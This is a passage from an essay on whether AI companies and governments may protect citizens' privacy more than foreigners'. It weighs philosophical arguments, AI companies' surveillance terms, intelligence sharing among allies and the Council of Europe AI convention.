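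Visas are harder to classify. If the journalist applies to visit the United States, an official can refuse, and armed officers will enforce the refusal. On Nagel's view, the journalist has no standing to demand equal consideration, because nobody is asking the journalist to accept American law. Other philosophers, such as Arash Abizadeh, think a guarded border coerces the people outside it too. Miller has replied that stopping someone from doing one thing is different from forcing them to do another. Either way, the visa decision may depend on surveillance, since Section 702 let agencies search intercepted messages to vet foreign travellers. A refusal based on a misread email harms the journalist, who will probably never learn the reason.

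Air strikes are the clearest problem for Nagel's argument. In March 2026 the American command running the strikes on Iran reportedly used Claude to identify targets. Iranians had no vote on those strikes, and bombing is a more extreme use of force than taxation. Nagel could reply that a state bombing foreigners does not demand their obedience or claim to speak in their name, so air strikes raise different questions from domestic law. That is true, but force needs no less justification when the state using it claims no authority over its victims.

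Laura Valentini's *Coercion and (global) justice* offers a way to keep what is plausible in Blake and Nagel without ignoring such cases. Valentini distinguishes coercion through a system of rules from coercion in which one agent interferes directly with another, and argues that both need justifying, but by different principles. An American taxpayer can ask whether the tax system is fair, while an Iranian under bombardment can ask whether the United States may interfere at all. On this account, a state owes both people a justification, though the justifications may differ.

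Force abroad also takes less dramatic forms. An article in Just Security lists several ways the United States can harm foreigners outside its territory, including nominating them for international sanctions lists that freeze their assets and stop them from travelling. It also cites a press report that the NSA had gathered evidence of visits to pornographic websites as part of a proposal to discredit people it believed were radicalizing others. In all these cases, the harm follows from surveillance.

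People arguing online about Anthropic's limit in early 2026 had the same disagreement. One thought domestic mass surveillance was far more dangerous than foreign surveillance, because a government has much more power over its own citizens. Another answered that the United States does things to foreigners that it cannot do to citizens, such as drone strikes. Someone also pointed out that the average non-American's life depends much more on their own government than on the US government. That is probably right on average, but it doesn't help a person on a target list. It also implies that the journalist in Nairobi most needs a rule that binds the Kenyan government, and an American citizenship rule doesn't do that.

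### A government that watches its voters

The best argument for special protection at home comes from *The Important, Justifiable, and Constrained Role of Nationality in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, which Swire, Woo and Desai wrote for the Hoover Institution in 2019. They argue that opposition parties and a free press stop governments from abusing their power, and that a government that can watch its opponents can weaken them. Watching people who have no part in a country's politics does not threaten its democracy in the same way. Stricter limits on watching a country's own people therefore protect everyone who depends on its democracy, including citizens whom no agency ever watches.

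Their main American example is Watergate, which began as surveillance of the opposition party's headquarters. In the same period the FBI and the CIA opened mail, tapped phones and infiltrated civil rights and antiwar groups. Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974 and FISA, both of which gave U.S. persons stronger protection than others. The group that reviewed the NSA's programmes for President Obama in 2013, which included Swire, called the special protections for U.S. persons "a crucial safeguard of democratic accountability".

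Amodei's claim that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values is a short version of the same argument. Unlike Miller's argument, it does not require anyone to feel attached to a nation. It also explains why surveillance in particular is dangerous, which Nagel's does not.

However, it does not fit the category of U.S. persons very well. The category includes green-card holders, who cannot vote in federal elections. The student cannot vote either, but can join a protest or write for a campus newspaper, and a government that wanted to weaken a protest movement would watch its foreign members too. Swire and colleagues contrast "nationals and near-nationals" with people who are neither nationals nor residents, and deliberately do not define the exact line, so a student who lives in Boston could plausibly fall on the protected side.

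The arguments from force and from voting therefore protect different people.

| | Lives under American law | Can vote in federal elections |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Yes | Yes |
| American living in Berlin | Partly, for example through taxes | Yes |
| German student in Boston | Yes | No |
| Undocumented worker in Texas | Yes | No |
| Kenyan journalist in Nairobi | No, though American force can still reach Nairobi | No |

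A universalist can accept everything Swire and colleagues claim about voters and still ask why the same strict rules should not cover everyone. Swire and colleagues predict that a country that had to use one standard for all would not choose the strict one, because wars and foreign crises would keep creating political support for more surveillance. Citizens would then end up with the weaker protection that foreigners have now.

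This is a prediction about politics, and it could be correct even if foreigners have an equal moral claim to protection. But it assumes that the only options are identical rules for citizens and foreigners or a large gap between them. The German judges chose neither in 2020, and Germans' own protection did not fall as a result. The prediction is a good reason not to insist on identical rules, but it does little to justify leaving the journalist with almost no protection.

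The premise that foreign surveillance does not endanger democracy also concerns only the watching state's own democracy. In the 2026 online debate, one participant objected that American intelligence had helped friendly governments crush dissent, citing Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, when the army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people. Robert Martens, an American embassy officer, acknowledged in 1990 that he had given Indonesian contacts lists of communists, which he said he had compiled from the party's own newspapers. The names were public, and the danger came from collecting them and handing them over. The number of deaths that resulted from the lists is disputed, but the people on them lived outside American law and could not vote in American elections.

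### Knowing what rivals intend

Swire and colleagues also argue that, for security, governments must be able to intercept foreigners' communications without the warrant they would need at home. Governments need to know what hostile states plan to do, but those states hide their plans, and police powers stop at the border. A judge in Washington, for example, cannot order a Russian general to hand over documents.

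Swire and colleagues describe a scale that runs from ordinary policing, with the strictest limits on surveillance, through foreign affairs and dealings with adversaries, to armed conflict, with the loosest. In their example, Crimea in 2014, the United States and its allies had good reason to find out what Russian forces would do before Russia annexed the peninsula, and afterwards they had to monitor whether economic sanctions were working. Nationality still matters, so an American businessperson travelling in Crimea would keep the usual protections until evidence appeared that they were working for Russia.

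Few universalists deny that a government may spy on a general who is preparing an invasion. They object that the argument justifies much less surveillance than agencies carry out. In their view, the need to know Russia's intentions justifies watching Russian commanders and officials, and perhaps the companies that supply them, but not collecting the location histories of a million Kenyans.

An intelligence officer might reply that nobody knows in advance whose messages will matter, and that the best clue to an invasion may come from a railway clerk or a soldier's mother. This is a serious argument, but it supports searching for particular information better than it supports keeping files on everyone whose messages are collected in the process. It also weakens as a person's connection to a hostile state becomes more remote, and the journalist in Nairobi may have none.

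### A right that does not depend on a passport

The law professor David Cole argues in *We Are All Foreigners* that privacy is "a human right, not a privilege of US citizenship". He wrote the piece for Just Security in 2013, as reports appeared that the NSA had collected data on tens of millions of French and Spanish phone calls. He reasons that human rights treaties describe privacy as a right of all human beings and that foreigners are just as vulnerable to wiretaps as Americans, so being a foreigner cannot by itself remove the protection.

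Cole adds three practical reasons. Americans are foreigners to every other government, and cannot expect those governments to respect their privacy if their own respects nobody else's. Communications now cross borders constantly, sometimes without the sender knowing. And intelligence agencies need help from foreign governments and foreign citizens, who are less likely to give it to a country that spies on them without good cause.

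Orin Kerr, another law professor, rejected both the principle and the practical reasons. In *A Reply to David Cole on Rights of Foreigners Abroad* (2013), he traced the disagreement to two ideas of what a government is. He thinks governments are legitimate because the governed consent to them, and that this consent creates rights and duties between a government and "its citizens and those in its territorial borders". Cole had asked whether Americans would be satisfied to let France collect all their communications merely because they were not French. Kerr answered that the question makes no sense, since Americans have no rights against the French government.

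If Kerr is right, the journalist in Nairobi has no claim against the NSA, however much it collects. But his position protects more people than some of the limits in the 2026 contracts do, because it covers everyone within the country's borders. The student and probably the worker would therefore have a claim.

The weakness in Kerr's argument is the step from consent to the absence of any duty. Consent can explain why a government may tax its citizens and why they may demand services in return, but not why it may do as it likes to people who never consented. Nagel also believes that justice in the full sense exists only within a state, yet he holds that outsiders have human rights no state may violate. Kerr could accept that a government may not torture foreigners but deny that privacy is a right of the same kind. The dispute would then be about how important privacy is, a narrower question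 than what a government is for.

Cole's practical reasons are weaker than his principle. Kerr, writing in Lawfare, was not persuaded that other countries' respect for Americans' privacy depends on how the United States treats their citizens. Swire and colleagues quote Tim Edgar, a former civil liberties lawyer who became an intelligence official, as warning that Russia, China and Iran "cannot be trusted to limit their intelligence capabilities". Cole answered in Just Security that other countries were already acquiring the same abilities, and that Britain's signals intelligence agency had reportedly helped the NSA to infiltrate Google and Yahoo. This shows that Americans' privacy is at risk too, but not that American restraint would change what China does. It might influence France or Germany. Cole's principle doesn't depend on reciprocity, since the journalist in Nairobi does not lose a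 human right because the Chinese government ignores it.

### What states owe to other states' citizens

Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, accepts that states have special duties to their citizens but gives them a different source. He argues that:

- Everyone has general duties to everyone else, both to avoid harming people and to help them.
- People often fulfil such duties better by dividing them up. If hundreds of bathers all swim out to save one person, several may drown, so a beach appoints a lifeguard.
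- States divide up the work of protecting people, and citizenship determines which state is responsible for whom.
- A state's special duty to its citizens is therefore its share of a duty to everyone.

Goodin treats the bond between compatriots as an administrative arrangement, useful as long as it works. On this view, a lifeguard may concentrate on one beach but may not push swimmers under at the next. Miller, by contrast, holds that the bond itself creates duties.

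Goodin also noticed that states must often treat foreigners better than their own people, and be "more scrupulous—not less" about harming them. A government may conscript its citizens, take their property for public use if it compensates them, and let factories pollute their air. It may not conscript foreigners, even those living in the country, or let the same fumes drift over the border. He argues that this is because a state may impose burdens on its citizens as part of schemes that benefit them all, while foreigners are outside those schemes.

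Goodin does not discuss spying, but the pattern could also apply to foreign surveillance. A programme that reads people's messages to prevent attacks on the United States reduces their privacy for the sake of American safety. An American in Ohio gains some security in return, while a journalist in Nairobi probably gains little. If surveillance resembles conscription or pollution, the American government needs a better reason to watch the journalist than to watch someone in Ohio.

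Goodin uses long-established international law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. That law has never clearly forbidden peacetime espionage, so a defender of foreign intelligence can use his method to argue that spying on foreigners might be an accepted exception. But states imprison the foreign spies they catch, which suggests they don't accept the practice. The custom also developed around spying on governments and armies, so it is little evidence that collecting the records of whole populations is accepted.

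Goodin's model also covers people whose own state fails them. Anyone without a competent protector becomes the responsibility of all states together, just as a hospital patient with no assigned doctor becomes the responsibility of the whole medical staff. Goodin mainly has refugees and stateless people in mind, but a reporter whom the Kenyan government wanted to jail would be in a similar position. The United States would have a strong reason not to give the Kenyan police its file on the reporter, though it would not have to rescue the reporter alone.

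### From priority to mass surveillance

None of the arguments for protecting compatriots first justifies mass surveillance of foreigners, except possibly Kerr's. Even if a government owes more to its own people, that does not determine how little protection it may give others. Parents may feed their own children first, but this does not entitle them to read their neighbours' letters to check for threats. Swire and colleagues make their conclusion depend on "baseline human rights protections" for everyone, and propose only "somewhat stricter standards" for a country's own people.

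Anyone defending mass surveillance abroad must also show that the gain in security outweighs the intrusion, either because foreigners' interest in privacy is weak enough or because the gain is large enough, and that no narrower method can achieve nearly as much. Both claims may be true of a particular programme, but the nationality of the people watched does not establish either, so the defence needs evidence about the programme itself.

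A universal rule need not end espionage. Wittes (2013) doubted that Cole had any clear idea of what a worldwide right to privacy would require, since hardly anyone thinks an agency should need a warrant for all foreign spying. A rule could instead let an agency read a person's messages only if it has specific grounds to expect information about a military threat or planned violence, an independent body approves, and the agency deletes the rest. Under this rule, the Russian general in 2014 would be a lawful target, as would the American in Berlin if there were good evidence that this person was passing military secrets to Moscow. The journalist would not become a target merely for having well-placed sources.

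Under this rule, an agency that must start with a particular person could not search a whole country's traffic for people it has never heard of, so it would sometimes miss someone it needed to find. Governments that accept universal rights but not this risk can allow broad searches under conditions, as Germany does.

The 2013 review group proposed a middle position for the United States. According to Government Executive (2014), it recommended that surveillance of non-Americans serve only national security and never commercial gain, and that no agency target people solely for their political views or religious convictions. It also wanted careful oversight, as much openness as security allowed, and the Privacy Act extended to foreigners unless there was a compelling reason against it. Charles C. W. Cooke of *National Review*, a British citizen and a critic of the NSA's domestic spying, thought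 this went too far. Protecting compatriots first and protecting everyone are closer in practice than the slogans suggest, since the proposals would have let the NSA keep spying on foreigners, and a member of the review group later wrote a defence of treating nationals differently.

### Public opinion

Surveys show how many people hold these views, but not whether the views are right. In the winter of 2014–15, 57 percent of American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center called it unacceptable for their government to monitor the communications of American citizens, while 54 percent found it acceptable to monitor those of foreign citizens. In most of the 44 countries Pew surveyed in 2014, majorities opposed American monitoring of their own country's citizens.

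American opinion may have shifted since. In 2021 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about reading emails between people outside the United States without a warrant. 46 percent were opposed and 27 percent in favour, compared with 30 percent opposed and 47 percent in favour ten years earlier. The opposition is notable because the question described the practice as a response to threats against the country. But all these surveys are from before AI could read intercepted messages cheaply, and the Pew and AP-NORC questions differ too much to compare directly.

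### Whether a company inherits a state's partiality

Even if the American government may favour Americans, it does not follow that Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft may, because most of the reasons for a state's partiality do not apply to companies. Goodin thinks the world has assigned the United States responsibility for protecting Americans, but no one has assigned it to OpenAI. A company does not tax or imprison anyone, so the argument from force gives it no special duty to Americans. Its American employees may feel the attachment that Miller describes, but they work alongside foreigners and sell to customers all over the world. The danger of governments watching their own voters does give a company a reason to refuse to help with such surveillance, but that reason applies equally in Kenya and the United States.

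A company that works for a government might still be justified in sharing that government's partiality toward its own citizens. Goodin compares states to lawyers, who may press their own clients' interests hard as long as everyone else has a lawyer too. A contractor on an American intelligence project is then something like the lawyer's assistant. The comparison fits a firm with one client better than a company that sells the same model to the public in many countries, including to people its government customer may be watching. An assistant may do only what the lawyer may do, so the company still has to ask whether the surveillance itself is justified.

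The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, require states to protect people within their territory or jurisdiction from abuses by others, including companies. They also give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, by avoiding harm themselves and trying to prevent or reduce harm that customers do with their products. This responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", so a company cannot meet it just by pointing out that American law allows a customer to watch foreigners.

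The principles do not rank victims by nationality. A company that cannot address every risk at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. By that standard, the risk that security forces will abduct a reporter takes priority over an agency's purchase of an American's shopping data, and a mass archive of phone calls takes priority over a single intercepted call. A clause that protects only U.S. persons would not be enough by itself, though a company could make up for it with other safeguards, such as refusing certain customers.

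The principles are not binding law, and the internationally recognized right to privacy they refer to does not rule out all spying. A company could follow them and still help an agency read the Russian general's messages. Under the principles, companies should also investigate how customers use their products. That is hardly possible on classified networks that the company cannot see, so for those contracts it has to do most of its checking before it signs.

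A strong reply is that elected governments should set the limits, because decisions about national security affect everyone in a country, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer made this argument against Anthropic, and a participant in the 2026 online debate found the idea of private companies overruling an elected government on autonomous weapons more frightening than the alternatives. The argument is convincing against a company that switches off a system in the middle of an operation because it dislikes the target. It is weaker against one that states its terms before the sale, because the government can refuse them, buy elsewhere or ask Congress for a law. But only a few companies can build the best models, so if all of them refused, the effect would be close to a veto.

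This reply also counts against limits that protect Americans. If companies should leave surveillance policy to elected officials, OpenAI was no more entitled to ask for a clause about U.S. persons than for one about Kenyans. A company that wants only the American clause needs a reason to distrust the government at home and trust it abroad. One reason, suggested by Swire and colleagues, is that officials have an obvious motive to watch the voters and reporters who could remove them from office.

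But elections restrain a government only on behalf of people who can vote or whom voters care about. An American who objects to being watched can vote against the president or write to a senator. The journalist in Nairobi can do neither, and depends on the Kenyan government to complain to Washington, which it will not do if it asked for the surveillance.

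## What happens to each rule when many countries sell the technology

The journalist in Nairobi would not be safe even if every country's companies protected their own people, as a small example shows. Under this rule, American companies would refuse to help anyone watch Americans, and Kenyan companies would do the same for Kenyans.

### Three countries, three sellers

Suppose the United States, Germany and Kenya each have one company that sells surveillance AI to all three governments. Everyone lives in their own country, so a rule protecting citizens and a rule protecting people on home soil cover the same people. Each government might want to watch any of the three populations, including its own, which makes nine pairs of government and population. A pair is open if at least one company will help that government watch that population.

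Under a seller's-country rule, each company exempts only its own nationals, so each of the three governments can still buy surveillance of all three populations, including its own. The American government can't use the American company to watch Americans, but it can buy from the German one. NSO's block on American +1 numbers had the same weakness, because a government could still use a rival's spyware.

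Under a customer's-country rule, every company forbids each government to watch its own population. Three pairs close and six stay open.

Companies refuse the same number of sales under these two rules. With three sellers, three governments and three populations, there are 27 possible sales, and under either rule each company turns down three, for a total of nine. Under the seller's-country rule, only one company refuses each pair of government and population, so the other two can still make the sale. Under the customer's-country rule, all three companies refuse the same three pairs.

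A universal rule closes all nine pairs, but only if the companies turn down all 27 sales. If one company defects, it reopens every pair for any government that can buy from it. A lone defector also has the whole market to itself, so the temptation to defect grows as more rivals comply. The customer's-country rule is just as fragile, because a single defector reopens all three pairs that the rule closed.

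The table counts the pairs that stay open. In the last two columns, each government may buy only from the company in its own country.

| Rule that the companies adopt | All comply | One defects and sells to everyone | Home sellers only, all comply | Home sellers only, one defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's country | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Customer's country | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Universal | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

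Governments often insist on home suppliers for classified work. The seller and the customer are then in the same country, so it no longer matters whose country "domestic" refers to. A company that doesn't keep to the limits also does less damage, because it can supply only its own government. But if a country has several capable companies, its government can pick the one with the weakest limits. A country with no capable company has to do without the technology or relax the requirement.

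The counts assume that the three products are equally good, that no government builds its own, that no licensing rule blocks a sale, and that each company knows whom its customers are watching. Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200 suggests that the last assumption is optimistic. The counts also leave out price. A government that has lost one of its three possible suppliers may have to pay more, so even the seller's-country rule might reduce surveillance a little. The three pairs that the customer's-country rule closes are also more dangerous than the others, because in those pairs the government can most easily arrest the people it watches.

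Open-weight models would change the result more than any of this, if they are good enough for the job. A government with enough computing power can run one without asking a seller, so all nine pairs would be open under every rule. The Malian system already uses a locally run model for its dossiers. Companies could still refuse to supply hosting, engineers or better models, which would matter most to governments with few engineers of their own.

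### When a partner does the watching

Intelligence sharing can undo the customer's-country rule even if every company obeys it. Suppose no company will help the American government watch Americans. The German government can still buy a system for watching Americans and pass the results to the American government, which can share results about Germans in return. Under a universal rule that everyone obeys, no government would have such results to trade.

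Critics have long suspected the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) of spying on one another's citizens to get around their own laws. Their agencies have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s under the UKUSA agreement. Snowden's documents showed that they had spied on one another's citizens and shared what they collected, though their governments maintain that this was legal. In 2013 a Canadian judge found that the country's security service had obtained warrants to watch Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask Five Eyes partners to help. This comes close to what the critics describe, although a judge had approved surveillance of those Canadians. The case is evidence of one evasion, but it does not show that the five countries have a standing arrangement to spy on one another's citizens.

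GISWatch's *Unmasking the Five Eyes’ global surveillance practices*, a civil society report, found no promise by the five countries not to spy on each other in the declassified papers of the 1940s and 1950s, though many people believe they made one. The partners seem to have only a general understanding that they will not target each other's citizens directly and will limit their use of what they pick up by accident. That is a citizenship rule covering five nationalities, so it would help the American in Berlin but not the German student in Boston. Outsiders cannot tell whether it still holds. An article in Just Security called on the US government to release the current version of the agreement, and warned that the reforms then proposed for Section 702 would not affect international sharing.

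Privacy International argues that the secrecy around these sharing arrangements allows intrusions that bypass domestic limits. Secrecy makes such abuse easier to commit and harder to rule out, but it doesn't show how often the abuse happens. The group also lists wider sharing arrangements, including one among 14 countries that include Germany.

Under section 9 of the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, nobody in the United Kingdom may ask a foreign authority to intercept the communications of a person they believe to be in the British Islands, unless a targeted warrant covers that person. The rule depends on location, so it would protect the Kenyan journalist on a trip to London but not a British citizen living in Nairobi. It also applies only to requests, so it does not by itself stop a foreign partner from offering intercepted communications unasked.

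The European Court of Human Rights examined an earlier version of these rules in *Big Brother Watch*. To request raw intercepts from another government, British agencies normally needed to have a warrant for the communications already and to be unable to obtain them under it without help. In exceptional cases a minister could personally approve a request without a warrant, as long as it was not a deliberate attempt to get around the law. The British government told the court that no request had ever been made this way. The judges found by twelve votes to five that the arrangements for receiving foreign intelligence respected the right to privacy, but they ruled unanimously that Britain's own bulk interception violated it.

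That is good evidence that Britain had adequate rules, but weaker evidence of what its agencies did, because the statement that no agency had used the exception came from the government. The rules also had a gap that AI may widen. They covered requests for "unanalysed" communications, and the safeguards for handling foreign material applied only if it "identified itself as the product of intercept". If an American model turned a thousand intercepted calls into a two-page profile of somebody in Leeds, a British agency could receive the profile with nothing in it to show where the information came from.

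According to the judgment, a coalition of groups that intervened in the case argued for a stricter test, under which states should not obtain from foreign authorities what they could not lawfully capture themselves. In the three-country example, this would stop the American, German and Kenyan governments from getting around the customer's-country rule. It could also force a government to refuse a partner's warning about an attack if the warning came from a call that its own agencies had no right to record. An emergency exception would deal with most such cases, but it would give agencies a reason to call many things emergencies.

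Sharing intelligence can also restrain governments. The American legal scholar Deeks (2016) argues that intelligence services constrain their partners when they carry out their own legal duties. Germany, for example, requires the BND to consider the danger to a person before it hands over data. If the BND held the journalist's messages and the Kenyan police asked for them, this rule would protect the journalist against the police. This works only if the partner with the stricter law has something the other wants.

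### What American companies promise abroad

Since July 2026, OpenAI has defined "domestic" by the customer's country. Its principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, meaning a government's mass surveillance "of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". If the customer is American, this covers the American in Ohio, the student and the worker, and also the American in Berlin if "population" includes citizens abroad. If the customer is Kenyan, it covers the journalist.

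This is much broader than the Pentagon contract, where the protection OpenAI added covers only "U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the principles apply to its existing work for the Pentagon and that the contract is consistent with them. But the principles are the company's own policy. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's models to monitor foreign students in bulk, OpenAI could object that this broke its principles, and the Pentagon could answer that it never agreed to them. The unpublished parts of the contract might settle the matter. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept in March that promoting a contract the public cannot read was "not sustainable".

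The definition covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis and monitoring, so a government that passes a law allowing a broad programme, with some limits, could argue that it has complied. Other parts of the ban, such as the one on retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, are firmer. The list does not include surveillance of foreigners abroad. OpenAI notes that states generally recognize a need for foreign intelligence, and its principles do not categorically exclude intelligence operations. They do exclude helping with gross violations of human rights, wherever the victims are. This might protect the journalist from an agency planning an abduction, but probably not from one that only reads email.

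OpenAI's protections depend partly on which governments it sells to. It says it will prioritize democratic partners, weigh their respect for human rights, and narrow or end a partnership if a government persistently goes against the principles. It admits that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and says alliance alone should not decide the question. The company expects its decisions to build up precedents, as common law courts do. But unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI promises only to share the precedents within the company, so a government's critics may never learn why it qualified.

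By July 2026 OpenAI had arrangements giving Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions access to its models for cyber defence. The announcement does not give their terms. Two broader agreements between AI companies and allied governments are public, but neither mentions surveillance. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers possible work on justice, defence and security, and is not legally binding. Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian Government (2026) commits the company to "upholding Australia's laws and values" and is not intended to have legal effect. So whom the British and Australian governments may use the models to watch depends on the companies' general policies and any separate contracts.

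Project Nimbus, Israel's $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon, shows how far a contract can depart from a company's public policy. Google has repeatedly said that its ordinary terms of service apply, and those terms forbid violating the legal rights of others. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government document under which only "adjusted" terms apply. The government may use any service in the companies' catalogues. A separate document rules out restrictions "of any kind" on software from other firms in the project's online marketplace.

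Israel's finance ministry called the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they limit surveillance or whom any limit protects. Google replied that it had been "very clear" about the contract, but it did not address the conflicting language. It may have had little choice about the terms. Before the bidding, one of its lawyers warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that the Israeli government could change it unilaterally. The Intercept (2025) later reported an internal document in which Google acknowledged that it would be unable to oversee how Israel used its tools.

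All these companies are American. Even if they all adopted OpenAI's definition, a government that wanted to watch its own people could look for a seller in another country, as in the three-country example.

### Conditions, bargains and treaties

One remedy is to put human rights conditions into the contracts. The EFF wants Google and Amazon to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus and to suspend services when there is a "credible risk" of serious harm, even without proof of misuse. The lower threshold makes sense, because a company will rarely have proof without a leak like the one that prompted Microsoft to act. But a government that fears losing a service mid-operation has good reason to demand terms like those of Nimbus or to buy from a domestic supplier. Such conditions amount to a universal rule that one seller adopts alone, so they work best when the customer has no equally good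 alternative.

States could also bargain with each other. The EU has some leverage to win the equal protection Irion wants for EU citizens' data, because a transatlantic agreement lets companies send personal data to the United States. Irion suspects that American intelligence agencies may no longer respect that agreement, but does not claim to have shown this.

In the three-country example, if the customer's-country rule leaves six pairs open and the United States and Germany then agree not to watch each other's people, two of those pairs close. The two governments can also no longer do each other's domestic spying, so a reciprocal agreement is a useful addition to a domestic limit. Everyone except the Kenyan government may still watch Kenyans, and Kenya may still watch Americans and Germans and sell what it learns. Closing the remaining four pairs takes two more agreements. Covering every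 pair of countries among the 193 members of the United Nations would take 18,528 agreements, and the countries with the least to offer would probably wait longest for theirs.

A treaty open to every country would avoid this. It could also bind governments as buyers, so it would apply whichever company they bought from, and even if they ran an open-weight model themselves. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention aims to make the use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan have signed.

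Signing does not bind a country to the whole treaty. The European Union ratified the convention on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but in late October the Dutch government's treaty database still showed no ratification by any of the 20 states that had signed. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Neither Kenya nor China was on the list of signatories.

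Even in force, the convention would do little to limit foreign intelligence. Article 3 exempts activities that protect a party's national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. It excludes national defence entirely. For the journalist, this raises the same dispute over whether the civil rights covenant applies abroad. The American government, which holds that the covenant does not apply outside its borders, could use AI to analyse the journalist's messages and maintain that it had met Article 3's condition.

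The convention is not much better at stopping sales. When the EU ratified it, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the convention to private companies, and only to those that market or use AI systems in the Union. A French company that sells a banned system to a ministry in Nairobi would therefore be no more restricted than before. Norway's declaration applies the convention's principles to private actors without that territorial wording.

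Irion proposes binding rules with a narrower security exception, limited to national defence and excluding wars of aggression. This would bring much of today's foreign surveillance under the rules, so the governments that do most of it would resist. They would also have trouble checking each other's compliance, because an agency can run a model on a classified network without anyone outside noticing, unlike missiles, which inspectors can count. The Five Eyes governments have not published the current rules for sharing what they already collect.
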